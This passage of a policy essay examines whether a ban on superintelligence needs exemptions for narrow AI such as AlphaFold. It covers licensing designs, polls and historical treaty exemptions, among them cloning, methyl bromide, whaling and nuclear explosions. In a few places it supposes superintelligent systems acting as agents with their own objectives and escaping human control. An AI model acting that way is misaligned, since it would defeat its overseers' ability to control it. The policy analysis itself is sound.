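A statute would also make the system harder to overturn. Just Security, a legal publication, argued in June that courts would quickly block compulsory permits with no plausible statutory basis. Export controls, which Congress had authorised for other purposes, gave the administration another option. An agency enforcing a superintelligence ban would need its own legal powers and would have to expect challenges from developers who regard model weights as protected speech.

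The order could even cover narrow systems, because its threshold concerns hacking ability and its text doesn't require a covered model to be general. A specialised program for finding software flaws might qualify, and its maker couldn't check because the tests are secret. Some secrecy is reasonable, since developers could train their models on published test questions. Examiners keep the next exam paper secret but publish the syllabus, the pass mark and the appeals procedure, and an AI licensing authority could do the same.

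### MIRI's hybrid and the Sanders–Casar reviews

Scher and colleagues combine the two approaches in their three tiers of training runs, which fits Kaplow's reasoning well. The many small runs fall under a rule that takes almost no effort to apply, so officials can spend their time on the few large ones.

In the middle tier, even a presumption of approval gives an applicant little certainty as long as the authority can keep extending its review. Drafters could fix this by allowing only one extension and requiring the authority to give written reasons for it.

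The two-member council is a bigger difficulty because American and Chinese companies compete, so either country could veto the other's genome model to protect its own companies and cite safety as the reason. For large general models, it is sensible to accept many wrongful refusals to prevent one wrongful permission, but this adds little safety when the applicant wants a model for breeding wheat. An independent scientific panel could decide the narrow cases and leave the general ones to the council.

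Roll Call reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would create a board to give the department scientific and technical advice. When reviewing a company's plans before development, the department would have no model to test and could examine only the planned code, data and compute. Officials could learn a lot from these about a DNA model trained from scratch, but much less about a general one.

A review before release lets officials test the finished general model, but its developer may already be using it for AI research and will press hard for approval. A review during training, with tests of saved copies at fixed points, would partly solve this problem.

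During the bill's initial pause, even a large scientific model that everyone agreed was harmless would have to wait. A category exemption written into the statute would apply from the first day, before the department had hired anyone.

### Which permission suits which system

| System | Suitable permission | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Models with one kind of input and one kind of result, such as AlphaFold 2, GraphCast and breast-screening software | Category, at any size | Developers train them from random weights |
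| Broad scientific models such as ESM3 and Evo 2 | Category up to about their present size, then a licence with a plan for changes | Unexpected abilities remain slight at that size |
| Biological design tools with high potential for misuse | Category under the ban, with a separate licence under biosecurity law | Someone passes such a law |
| Small general models | Category based on compute | The authority lowers the limit as training methods improve |
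| Large general models, including those inside medical or scientific products | Individual licence, with reviews before, during and after training | The authority has experts, publishes its criteria and answers to the courts |

The assumption about large general models is the hardest to satisfy, judging by the events of 2026. An authority with too few experts might approve a dangerous model because its staff did not know what to test, and a corrupt one might approve it as a favour. If lawmakers expect either problem, they would do better to forbid large general models outright, as MIRI's draft does, and accept the loss of some useful ones. A fixed limit can also be wrong, but a company can't use its influence with an official to get around it.

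Category exemptions also depend on the authority, though less than individual licences do. Companies will lobby over the wording, and some will misdescribe their models. But any wording the lobbyists win is published and applies to their competitors too. Developers should have to file a short signed description of their model before they use a category, so that an inspector can later compare it with the training records.

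Lawmakers also have to decide what happens when the authority misses a deadline. A missed deadline should count as approval for a crop-genome model just over the size limit, because a mistaken permission would probably do little harm and the authority could still withdraw it if the model stayed on a monitored server. It should count as refusal for a large general model, which would give the developer a strong reason to lobby for a better-staffed authority.

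## Do exemptions win support for a ban?

Many supporters of a ban hope that exemptions will help to pass it. A law against all advanced AI would give almost everyone who benefits from AI a reason to oppose it. Radiologists would worry about their screening software, biologists about AlphaFold, small firms about the models they train for farms and factories, and patients about new drugs. The companies trying to build superintelligence could then claim to speak for all of them. An exemption spares these other groups, so only a few developers still have much to lose. It also gives legislators an easy reply to anyone who accuses them of being against technology.

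The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A ban on superintelligence imposes heavy costs on a handful of very rich companies and spreads its benefits over everyone, so the companies will probably lobby harder than the public. An exemption can't change that, but it can deprive the companies of respectable allies. They need such allies because 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies in September 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

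The case against exemptions is also political. A campaigner who praises AI for curing diseases has already accepted much of what the companies say, and the companies can reply that a more capable system would cure more. An exemption also turns a debate about whether to build superintelligence into one about which systems count as narrow, a subject developers know far more about than anyone else in the debate. It may also disappoint allies who want a halt because of lost jobs, new data centres or chatbots for children, since the law would not address any of these.

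### What the polls can and can't settle

No published survey experiment appears to have tested which side is right. Researchers could run one quite cheaply by describing a ban with an exemption for science and medicine to a random half of respondents, and the same ban without the exemption to the rest. With 1,000 people in each half, they could detect a difference of about 4.4 percentage points or more. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) includes questions about bans on smarter-than-human AI, very large data centres and sentient robots, but none of those bans has an exemption.

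Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the Future of Life Institute's survey of October 2025, which asked about benefits as well as danger. The firm interviewed 2,000 American adults, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, and first described two kinds of system to them. "Expert-level AI" would pursue complex goals independently and match skilled people across a wide range of tasks, including scientific research and medicine. "Superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks.

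The Future of Life Institute's own survey summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 64 per cent of respondents wanted superhuman AI either never developed or delayed until it is proven safe and controllable. Fifty-seven per cent wanted the same for expert-level AI. Yet 83 per cent called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI. Both views were more common among respondents who knew most about current AI. Of these, 91 per cent called curing diseases a good reason, and 71 per cent wanted expert-level AI delayed or never developed.

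Many people want the medical benefits of advanced AI and still want to stop or delay it, as the coalition argument requires. But Bryson Gillette's survey didn't offer narrow AI as a third choice. The expert-level system it described is close to the full AGI that Aguirre would also ban, so respondents were praising a benefit of a system that most exemptions wouldn't cover. Many favoured delay even without a promise that other AI would supply the cures, so the exemption may be less necessary than its advocates think.

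Polls suggest that some uses of narrow AI are popular. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) reports a Pew survey in which 74 per cent said AI should play a role in weather forecasting and 70 per cent wanted it to help detect financial crime. Most respondents were also comfortable with AI helping to develop new medicines.

Americans like other narrow systems much less. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), few were comfortable with AI screening health insurance claims (23 per cent), loan applications (27 per cent) or job applications (30 per cent). All three programs could be as narrow as a weather model. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found Americans divided even about AI's effect on health care. A campaigner who promises to protect "narrow AI" is therefore defending some products that few Americans are comfortable with,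 and would do better to promise to protect cancer screening specifically.

Four polls from 2026 were about stopping or restricting the most capable AI. The wording of Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) is close to that of the *Statement on Superintelligence*. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Bryson Gillette poll about AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters chose between paired policies, including a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's. Quinnipiac offered respondents four speeds of AI development.

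| Poll | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, February | 1,004 likely voters | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support? | 69% agree, 9% disagree, 24% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Same voters | Temporary ban or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |
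| Mousicos, September | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% opposed |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | US adults | How fast should companies develop AI? | 30% stop powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Support for a ban ranges from 21 to 69 per cent in these results, a far wider range than a change in public opinion over eight months could plausibly explain. Some of the difference comes from the question format, since people tend to agree with a statement when they aren't offered an alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it, but only 21 per cent preferred a ban to mandatory standards.

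The same survey includes the closest thing to a test of softening a ban, though it concerns data centres. Given a choice between banning a local data centre and allowing it with no AI-specific rules, 57 per cent chose the ban. When the data centre came with safety, security and job protections, support for the ban fell to 38 per cent, and 47 per cent chose to allow it. Many people who choose a ban seem to object mainly to the lack of rules.

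A ban on superintelligence that left other AI legal under ordinary safety rules would closely resemble the standards that 66 per cent chose, so it might attract some of them. But they might also decide that if rules are good enough for the exempt systems, they are good enough for the banned ones. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reports a September 2026 poll, also found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI and wanted to slow its development without stopping it.

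If 69 per cent of voters already support a prohibition, an exemption also has fewer voters to win over than to lose. Losing 1 per cent of supporters would lower total support by 0.69 points, while winning over 1 per cent of everyone else would raise it by only 0.31. To raise total support, an exemption would have to win over the others at more than twice the rate at which it lost supporters. Its main value may be in keeping hospitals and universities from lobbying against the bill, which opinion polls don't measure.

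A tool exemption also doesn't address what worries people most. Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing it. Someone in the larger group might reasonably ask why a law against superintelligence still allows the sale of tools that people can misuse. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), a survey of 2,140 adults, found that Democrats and Republicans gave similarly high priority to keeping AI under human control and to promoting innovation. A legislator could easily cite that finding in favour of an exemption, but respondents rated each goal separately, without having to choose between them.

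### Reactions to the Sanders–Casar bill

The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act tried to separate AI developers from everyone else. In its first announcement, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office described the target as "AI oligarchs" building machines that humans cannot control. Casar's remark about medical breakthroughs served the same purpose, but his and Sanders's summary contained no exemption to support it.

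The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, had objected on the day of the announcement, nearly three weeks earlier. Its president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He argued that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research and lower costs for families. He called AI's benefits tangible and many of its worst risks speculative, and wanted safety research to continue alongside more capable AI. He also warned that China would not stop, so a ban would give it a strategic advantage without removing the danger.

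A written exemption would have answered some of Castro's objections. He could hardly have called the bill a "sweeping ban on future advances" if its first page had listed drug discovery and cancer screening as legal. He would have had to argue that narrow tools can't deliver the breakthroughs, a more specific claim that is easier to check. But he was talking about "more capable AI systems", and some of the benefits he has in mind probably need general models. His point about China would still apply whatever the bill exempted.

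The same is true of President Trump, who told the UN General Assembly that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". An exemption can reassure someone who fears losing other kinds of AI, but not someone who wants superintelligence itself. The magazine Reason complained that the bill outlaws today's leading models. An exemption for existing chatbots would have addressed that objection, but one for narrow AI would not.

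Some likely allies also withheld support. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but didn't endorse their ban. Roll Call quotes the group's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, as saying that "a more measured approach is necessary". Three weeks earlier, he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. Neither he nor the article mentions exemptions. He may have thought the pause on all advanced AI went too far, in which case a clearer list of permitted systems might have helped. Or he may have wanted China to be bound first. Casar said some people in the tech industry also opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

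The bill's supporters include employees of the companies it targets. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. In the quoted remarks, both talked about catastrophe without mentioning what would stay legal. Developers are evidently less united than the coalition argument assumes, and fear of superintelligence was enough to win over some of their staff. That fear had not persuaded most of Congress, and the report described the bill as unlikely to pass.

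### What ControlAI and MIRI tell legislators

ControlAI presents permitted AI as a benefit worth protecting. In its campaign statement for British parliamentarians, it credits specialised AI in science and medicine with boosting growth and public services, then warns that superintelligence would threaten national security. A parliamentarian who signs the statement can therefore support AI while opposing superintelligence.

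Andrea Miotti, the group's founder, describes no permitted systems in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), an essay for general readers. The essay argues from national security, stressing that superintelligent systems would be agents with their own objectives and could not serve as anyone's tools. Miotti counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who have warned of extinction and called for binding limits, up to a ban. There is no way to tell how many of them needed reassurance about specialised AI before giving their support.

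Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, also argues for a ban without mentioning exemptions. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Browne compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons and argues that no state has an interest in letting anyone build something that no one can control. This argument appeals to people whose main concern is defence. A paragraph about breast screening might only distract them, though a health minister would probably ask about it at once.

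MIRI's draft treaty, which is aimed at governments, includes a clause for cars and medicine. The clause is less useful for building a coalition than it sounds, because a carmaker can't be sure of winning the council's vote and so still has a reason to lobby against the treaty. Writing an exempt category into the treaty's text would give the carmaker what it wants before any vote.

### The United Nations talks on human cloning

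Governments once tried to negotiate a worldwide ban on human cloning while arguing over an exemption for its medical use. Scientists would replace the nucleus of an egg with one from a body cell and grow the egg into an embryo. In reproductive cloning, they would then implant the embryo in a womb. In therapeutic cloning, the medical use, they would extract stem cells from the embryo after a few days for research or treatment, which destroys it.

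In 2001, after several doctors announced plans to clone babies, France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to negotiate a treaty against reproductive cloning. No government defended the practice. The two countries proposed to ban reproductive cloning first, because they expected everyone to agree to that, and leave therapeutic cloning for later. Germany proposed this even though its own law banned both.

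The United States, Spain, Costa Rica and the Vatican, which attended as an observer, wanted a treaty against cloning for both reproduction and research. They considered it wrong to create human embryos in order to destroy them, and thought that a partial ban would amount to approving the practice. They also argued that a partial ban would be hard to enforce, because once laboratories were full of cloned embryos, only implanting one would separate legal research from a crime. Britain, Belgium, China and others hoped the research would lead to treatments for diseases such as diabetes and Parkinson's, and would not accept a treaty that stopped it.

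By 2003 delegates had two rival drafts. Costa Rica's would have banned all human cloning. Belgium's would have banned reproductive cloning everywhere and let each country decide whether to prohibit, suspend or regulate therapeutic cloning. Before delegates could vote on either, Iran, on behalf of the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the matter for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. The General Assembly later shortened the delay to one year.

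Costa Rica and Belgium reintroduced their drafts in 2004, with about 60 sponsors for Costa Rica's and about 20 for Belgium's. Neither side could expect the other to join its treaty, so both gave up on a treaty and accepted an Italian proposal for a declaration. The General Assembly adopted it in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit "all forms of human cloning inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and the protection of human life. Governments could interpret that phrase as they liked, and the declaration was not binding. Britain voted against it and continued to license therapeutic cloning.

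The failure makes sense if each side's preferences looked roughly like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that wanted the research | Ban with an exemption | No treaty | Total ban |
| Countries that opposed all cloning | Total ban | No treaty | Ban with an exemption |

Everyone wanted to stop reproductive cloning, but each side preferred no treaty to the other side's treaty, so a treaty would have lost one group's support whether or not it included the exemption. Vague wording had little to do with the dispute, since implanting an embryo is a single act and much easier to define than the difference between a narrow model and a general one.

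Exemptions may be less likely to cause the same split over a superintelligence ban. Costa Rica and its allies split from the others because they thought the exempted research was itself wrong. Few people think that about AlphaFold, and someone who fears human extinction should prefer a ban with a generous exemption to no ban at all. People who oppose AI because of jobs or data centres are in a position closer to Costa Rica's, since what they object to would remain legal. If they held the deciding votes, they might behave as Costa Rica did.

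AI is the harder case in another way. Hardly anyone stood to make money from cloned babies, and no government believed it needed them to keep up with a rival. The world's richest companies want to build superintelligence, and the president of the United States wants to win the race to it, so there is no agreement on banning it like the one the cloning talks started from. The failure of those talks also did limited damage, because dozens of countries banned reproductive cloning under their own laws and nobody is known to have cloned a baby. National bans would give much less protection against superintelligence, since a system that escaped control in one country could harm people in every other country.

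## Do exemptions grow until they weaken the rule?

In the UN cloning talks, opponents of a partial ban feared that legal research would make the forbidden act hard to police. An exemption for narrow AI could likewise make a ban on superintelligence hard to police some years after it took effect. Exemption creep is the gradual widening of an exemption until it covers what lawmakers wanted to stop. More use of exempt systems isn't creep by itself. If hospitals bought ten times as many breast-screening programs, an exemption for such programs would be working as intended.

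An exemption can grow in several ways. People can relabel a forbidden activity, for example by calling a large chatbot medical technology. Those who depend on the exemption can lobby to keep or widen it, and they may have more money for lobbying the longer it lasts. A government or company may be allowed to decide whether its own activity qualifies (self-certification). Technical change can also make an old category cover new things without anyone acting in bad faith, as when better training methods produce a stronger model within the same compute limit.

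Several treaties have had exemptions for long enough to show how often this happens.

### Methyl bromide and the ozone layer

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil before planting. It damages the ozone layer, so the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, required developed countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. Governments could still request exemptions for critical uses.

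These exemptions were hard to get. A country had to nominate a particular use and show that growers had no feasible alternative and couldn't rely on existing stocks. A committee of experts reviewed the request and could recommend a smaller amount. The treaty's members then approved a specific number of tonnes for a given year, and the country had to account for what it used.

Approved critical uses of methyl bromide fell from 16,050 tonnes for 2005 to about 3,900 for 2010, 745 for 2015 and 3.9 for 2024, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). The only critical-use exemption for 2025 allowed 2.85 tonnes for young strawberry plants in Canada. The Montreal Protocol parties' *Decision XXXVI/8* records Canada's commitment not to apply for an exemption for 2026. Farms.com's *Do you use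 Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025) reports that Canada's pesticide regulator has cancelled the use of the gas on soil before planting.

The start was less promising. The United States received about 60 per cent of the tonnage approved for 2005, and that year its environmental regulator authorised another 611 tonnes and amended its list of exempted uses (EPA 2005). American companies also held nearly 13,000 tonnes in stock in 2004, so the approved amounts overstate how quickly growers gave up the gas. Developing countries had replaced 91.5 per cent of their controlled uses by the 2015 deadline, largely through projects that an international fund and other donors paid for.

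The same treaty has exemptions with no limit on quantity. Countries may use methyl bromide to fumigate goods so that pests don't cross borders. They may also use any controlled chemical as feedstock, the raw material for making another chemical. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) gives the amounts for both.

| Exemption | 2010 | 2024 | Limit |
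|---|---|---|---|
| Critical uses of methyl bromide | 3,900 tonnes | 3.9 tonnes | Set for each country, use and year |
| Quarantine and pre-shipment uses of methyl bromide | 10,956 tonnes | 8,003 tonnes | None |
| Feedstock uses of all controlled chemicals | 1.06 million tonnes | 2.16 million tonnes | None |

Critical uses fell by 99.9 per cent and quarantine uses by 27 per cent. American quarantine use more than halved, but India's more than quadrupled. Whether a country has broken the treaty can also depend on which category its use falls into. Sri Lanka first reported methyl bromide consumption for 2024 that exceeded its limit of zero, then confirmed that all of it had been for quarantine and shipping, which made it legal. Nothing suggests that Sri Lanka cheated, but a country that wanted to cheat could falsely make the same correction.

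The doubling of feedstock use isn't necessarily exemption creep. Nearly a fifth of the increase comes from chemicals that the treaty didn't yet control in 2010, and factories turn most feedstock into something else before it can reach the air. According to EFCTC, an industry body, emissions from feedstock in the European Union were 0.03 per cent of the amount used in 2024. However, the EU accounts for less than 5 per cent of the world total, and other countries may leak more.

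A separate exemption for laboratories has no end date, yet countries reported producing only 96 tonnes of phased-out chemicals for their own essential or critical uses in 2024. Laboratories probably need too little of these chemicals for anyone to build a business on supplying them.

### Whaling for science

Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention lets each government issue its citizens permits to kill whales for scientific research, in whatever numbers it "thinks fit". Whalers may sell the meat. A scientific committee can comment on a permit but can't refuse it. The exemption became much more important after the International Whaling Commission, which runs the convention, agreed in 1982 to halt commercial whaling.

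Iceland was bound by the halt to commercial whaling but kept whaling under research permits. It killed an average of 90 whales a year from 1986 to 1989 and exported most of the products to Japan, according to *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency and other campaign groups. The report calls this commercial whaling under another name.

Japan's programme was larger and lasted longer. The International Whaling Commission's *Total catches* lists 273 whales killed under permit in the Antarctic in the 1987/88 season, 440 in 1995/96 and 866 in 2005/06. Australia sued in 2010. *Australia v. Japan*, from the American Society of International Law, explains that Japan replied that research whaling was wholly outside the convention and that the court had no power to judge its permits. That reading would have let Japan alone decide what counted as research.

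The summary of the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) states that the purpose of a hunt "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". The court asked whether the design and scale of Japan's whaling programme were reasonable for its stated aims, and avoided defining good science. Japan had roughly doubled its target for minke whales with little explanation and set no end date. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, it could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, and neither addressed the programme's objectives. The court voted 12 to 4 that the permits weren't for scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them.

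Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. It then began a new programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year, according to the Institute of Cetacean Research, which ran the hunts. The judgment had some effect, since the new target was about a third of the old one. But Japan's actual catch went up, because it had killed only 103 whales in 2012/13 and 251 in 2013/14. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on Whaling under Special Permit* (2014) calls the judgment a "highly authoritative guide" to Article VIII, but acknowledges that it binds only the countries in the case.

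Even with this loophole, the halt on commercial whaling greatly reduced the number of whales killed. Japan and the Soviet Union killed 4,969 whales in the Antarctic in 1986/87, the last commercial season there. Japan's largest catch under permit was about a sixth of that.

### India's peaceful explosion

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises its members' right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, with no limit on how much they use or for how long. Members without nuclear weapons must accept international inspections of their nuclear material.

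When diplomats negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and extract gas. A device for digging a canal could also destroy a city, so the treaty forbids members without nuclear weapons to make nuclear explosives for any purpose. Countries that already had the weapons were supposed to share the benefits of peaceful explosions with them.

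India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 it carried out what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors monitored it, and India decided for itself that the explosion counted as peaceful. Raja Ramanna, the physicist who led the project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb. India tested more bombs in 1998 and declared itself a nuclear power.

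India's 1974 nuclear test shows that a promise about purpose is weak when the permitted object is identical to the forbidden one and the owner interprets the promise. It doesn't show that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's own exemption failed, because India hadn't joined the treaty. Supplier countries responded with stricter export rules. In 1996 governments agreed on a treaty that would ban peaceful nuclear explosions along with weapons tests, but it has never entered into force.

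Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have mostly kept to peaceful uses, with serious exceptions. North Korea developed much of its nuclear programme as a member, then announced its withdrawal in 2003 and built weapons.

### Chemical weapons and the purpose test

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bases its exemptions on purpose. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or research, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. The convention therefore lets a water company keep tonnes of chlorine for its treatment plants while forbidding an army to put the same chlorine in shells.

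The convention supports this test with quantity limits and inspections. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total, for all permitted purposes, of the nerve agents and other chemicals on the convention's strictest list. Scher and colleagues note that members have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. Members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023.

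A definition based on purpose also covers poisons that nobody had invented or listed when diplomats wrote it. The Novichok nerve agents weren't on the strictest list when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but using them as weapons was already illegal.

The convention's exemption for using some toxic chemicals in law enforcement did cause a long dispute. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. The convention's members took until 2021 to decide that releasing such chemicals into the air is not legitimate law enforcement. By contrast, Syria's chlorine attacks were plain violations that no exemption covered.

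### Which features went with shrinking exemptions

| Exemption | Who decides | Quantity limit | End date | Outside review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical uses of methyl bromide | All members | Yes | Set for each year | Yes, before approval | Nearly gone |
| Quarantine uses of methyl bromide | Each country | No | No | Reports only | Fell by 27 per cent in 14 years |
| Research whaling | Each government | Set by that government | No | Advice only, until the court case | Tripled, then target cut |
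| Peaceful nuclear energy | The treaty | No | No | Inspections | Mostly peaceful, with serious exceptions |
| India's reactor | India, in practice | No | No | None | Nuclear explosion |
| Toxic chemicals for peaceful uses | The convention | Must fit the purpose | No | Inspections | Large legal industry, dispute over policing |

The critical-use exemption, which nearly disappeared, had all three safeguards. The clearest cases of creep, whaling and the Indian reactor, both relied on self-certification. End dates seem to matter less when outsiders can inspect, since the permanent exemptions for nuclear energy and toxic chemicals have mostly covered what their drafters intended.

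Six cases can't prove much, especially when they are famous partly because of how they turned out. Farmers also had other ways to treat soil, while whalers who wanted to sell whale meat had no substitute. The cause may run the other way, because governments may accept strict limits mainly on things they already expect to give up. The laboratory exemption also had no end date and still stayed small.

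### How the AI proposals compare

MIRI's draft provides strong outside review, because its technical body and its council can each refuse an exemption. But the exemption clause sets no limit on the total compute that exempted projects may use, and no end date for exemptions. By contrast, emergency reductions in the compute limits lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them.

Aguirre's safe harbours also involve outside review, since someone other than the developer can reject the safety case. His compute caps and the Sanders–Casar bill's threshold limit the size of each model, but not how many models a company can train.

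Drafters could copy the critical-use system by setting a yearly total for all exempted training above the normal limit. A fixed total wouldn't be enough, because training is becoming more efficient. Approved critical uses of methyl bromide fell by an average of about 35 per cent a year between 2005 and 2024. If training efficiency tripled each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a total that shrank at that rate would still permit almost twice as much effective training each year as the year before (0.65 × 3 = 1.95). To keep effective training constant, the total would have to fall by two thirds a year.

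Yearly permission would make long projects hard to plan. A drug company, for example, can't base ten years of work on a model that might become illegal next year. To avoid this, the permission to train could expire while the finished model stayed legal. Small models like AlphaFold could have a permanent exemption, as laboratory chemicals do, because little is at stake if a few people misuse the exemption. Large general models with a medical or scientific label are closer to India's reactor, and their owners shouldn't decide what the label means.

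### Pressure on the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion has no quantity limit, no end date and no review by the EU's AI regulators. The word "exclusively" makes it harder to avoid the Act by relabelling a civilian system as military, since a company that sells the same system to an army and a hospital must still follow the Act for the system it sells to the hospital. The exclusion also has a legal reason, because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states.

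The same exclusion could defeat the purpose of a ban on superintelligence. Armed forces might be among those most eager to build such a system, and a defence ministry's ownership would not make it easier to control. The first article of Scher and colleagues' proposal avoids this problem by binding governments as well as companies.

The Act's rules for high-risk uses have also come under pressure. Most of them were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the main date to December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

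Lobbying probably explains part of the postponement, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late. The same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of people, so lawmakers weren't simply loosening the Act. For the companies concerned, the postponement has much the same effect as a wider exemption, but it lasts only sixteen months.

### Strict bans erode too

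Supporters of exemptions can reply that a ban without them might fare no better, because people break it or governments abandon it. Factories in eastern China kept making CFC-11, a chemical used in insulating foam, years after the Montreal Protocol's 2010 deadline, until scientists traced rising emissions to the region. The halt on commercial whaling doesn't bind Norway, because Norway objected to it, as the whaling convention allows. Norway's commercial catch grew from 157 whales in 1993 to 581 in 2022.

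Japan left the whaling commission in 2019 and authorised commercial whaling in its own waters, as Hakai Magazine reports. It had killed 640 whales under research permits in the last full year it used them, counting the Antarctic season that began in 2018. In 2022 it killed 270 commercially, and it no longer hunts in the Antarctic. The research exemption kept Japan in the convention for three decades, but for much of that time Japan killed more whales a year than it did after leaving.

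A similar departure from a superintelligence ban could be much worse. Scher and colleagues consider even one superintelligence built outside the agreement as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. Some growth in exemptions would therefore be worth tolerating to keep a major power in the agreement, provided the exemptions didn't let that country build superintelligence anyway. Exempting crop-genome models could help keep it in at little risk. Exempting its armed forces might also persuade it to stay, but it could then keep trying to build superintelligence while still a member.
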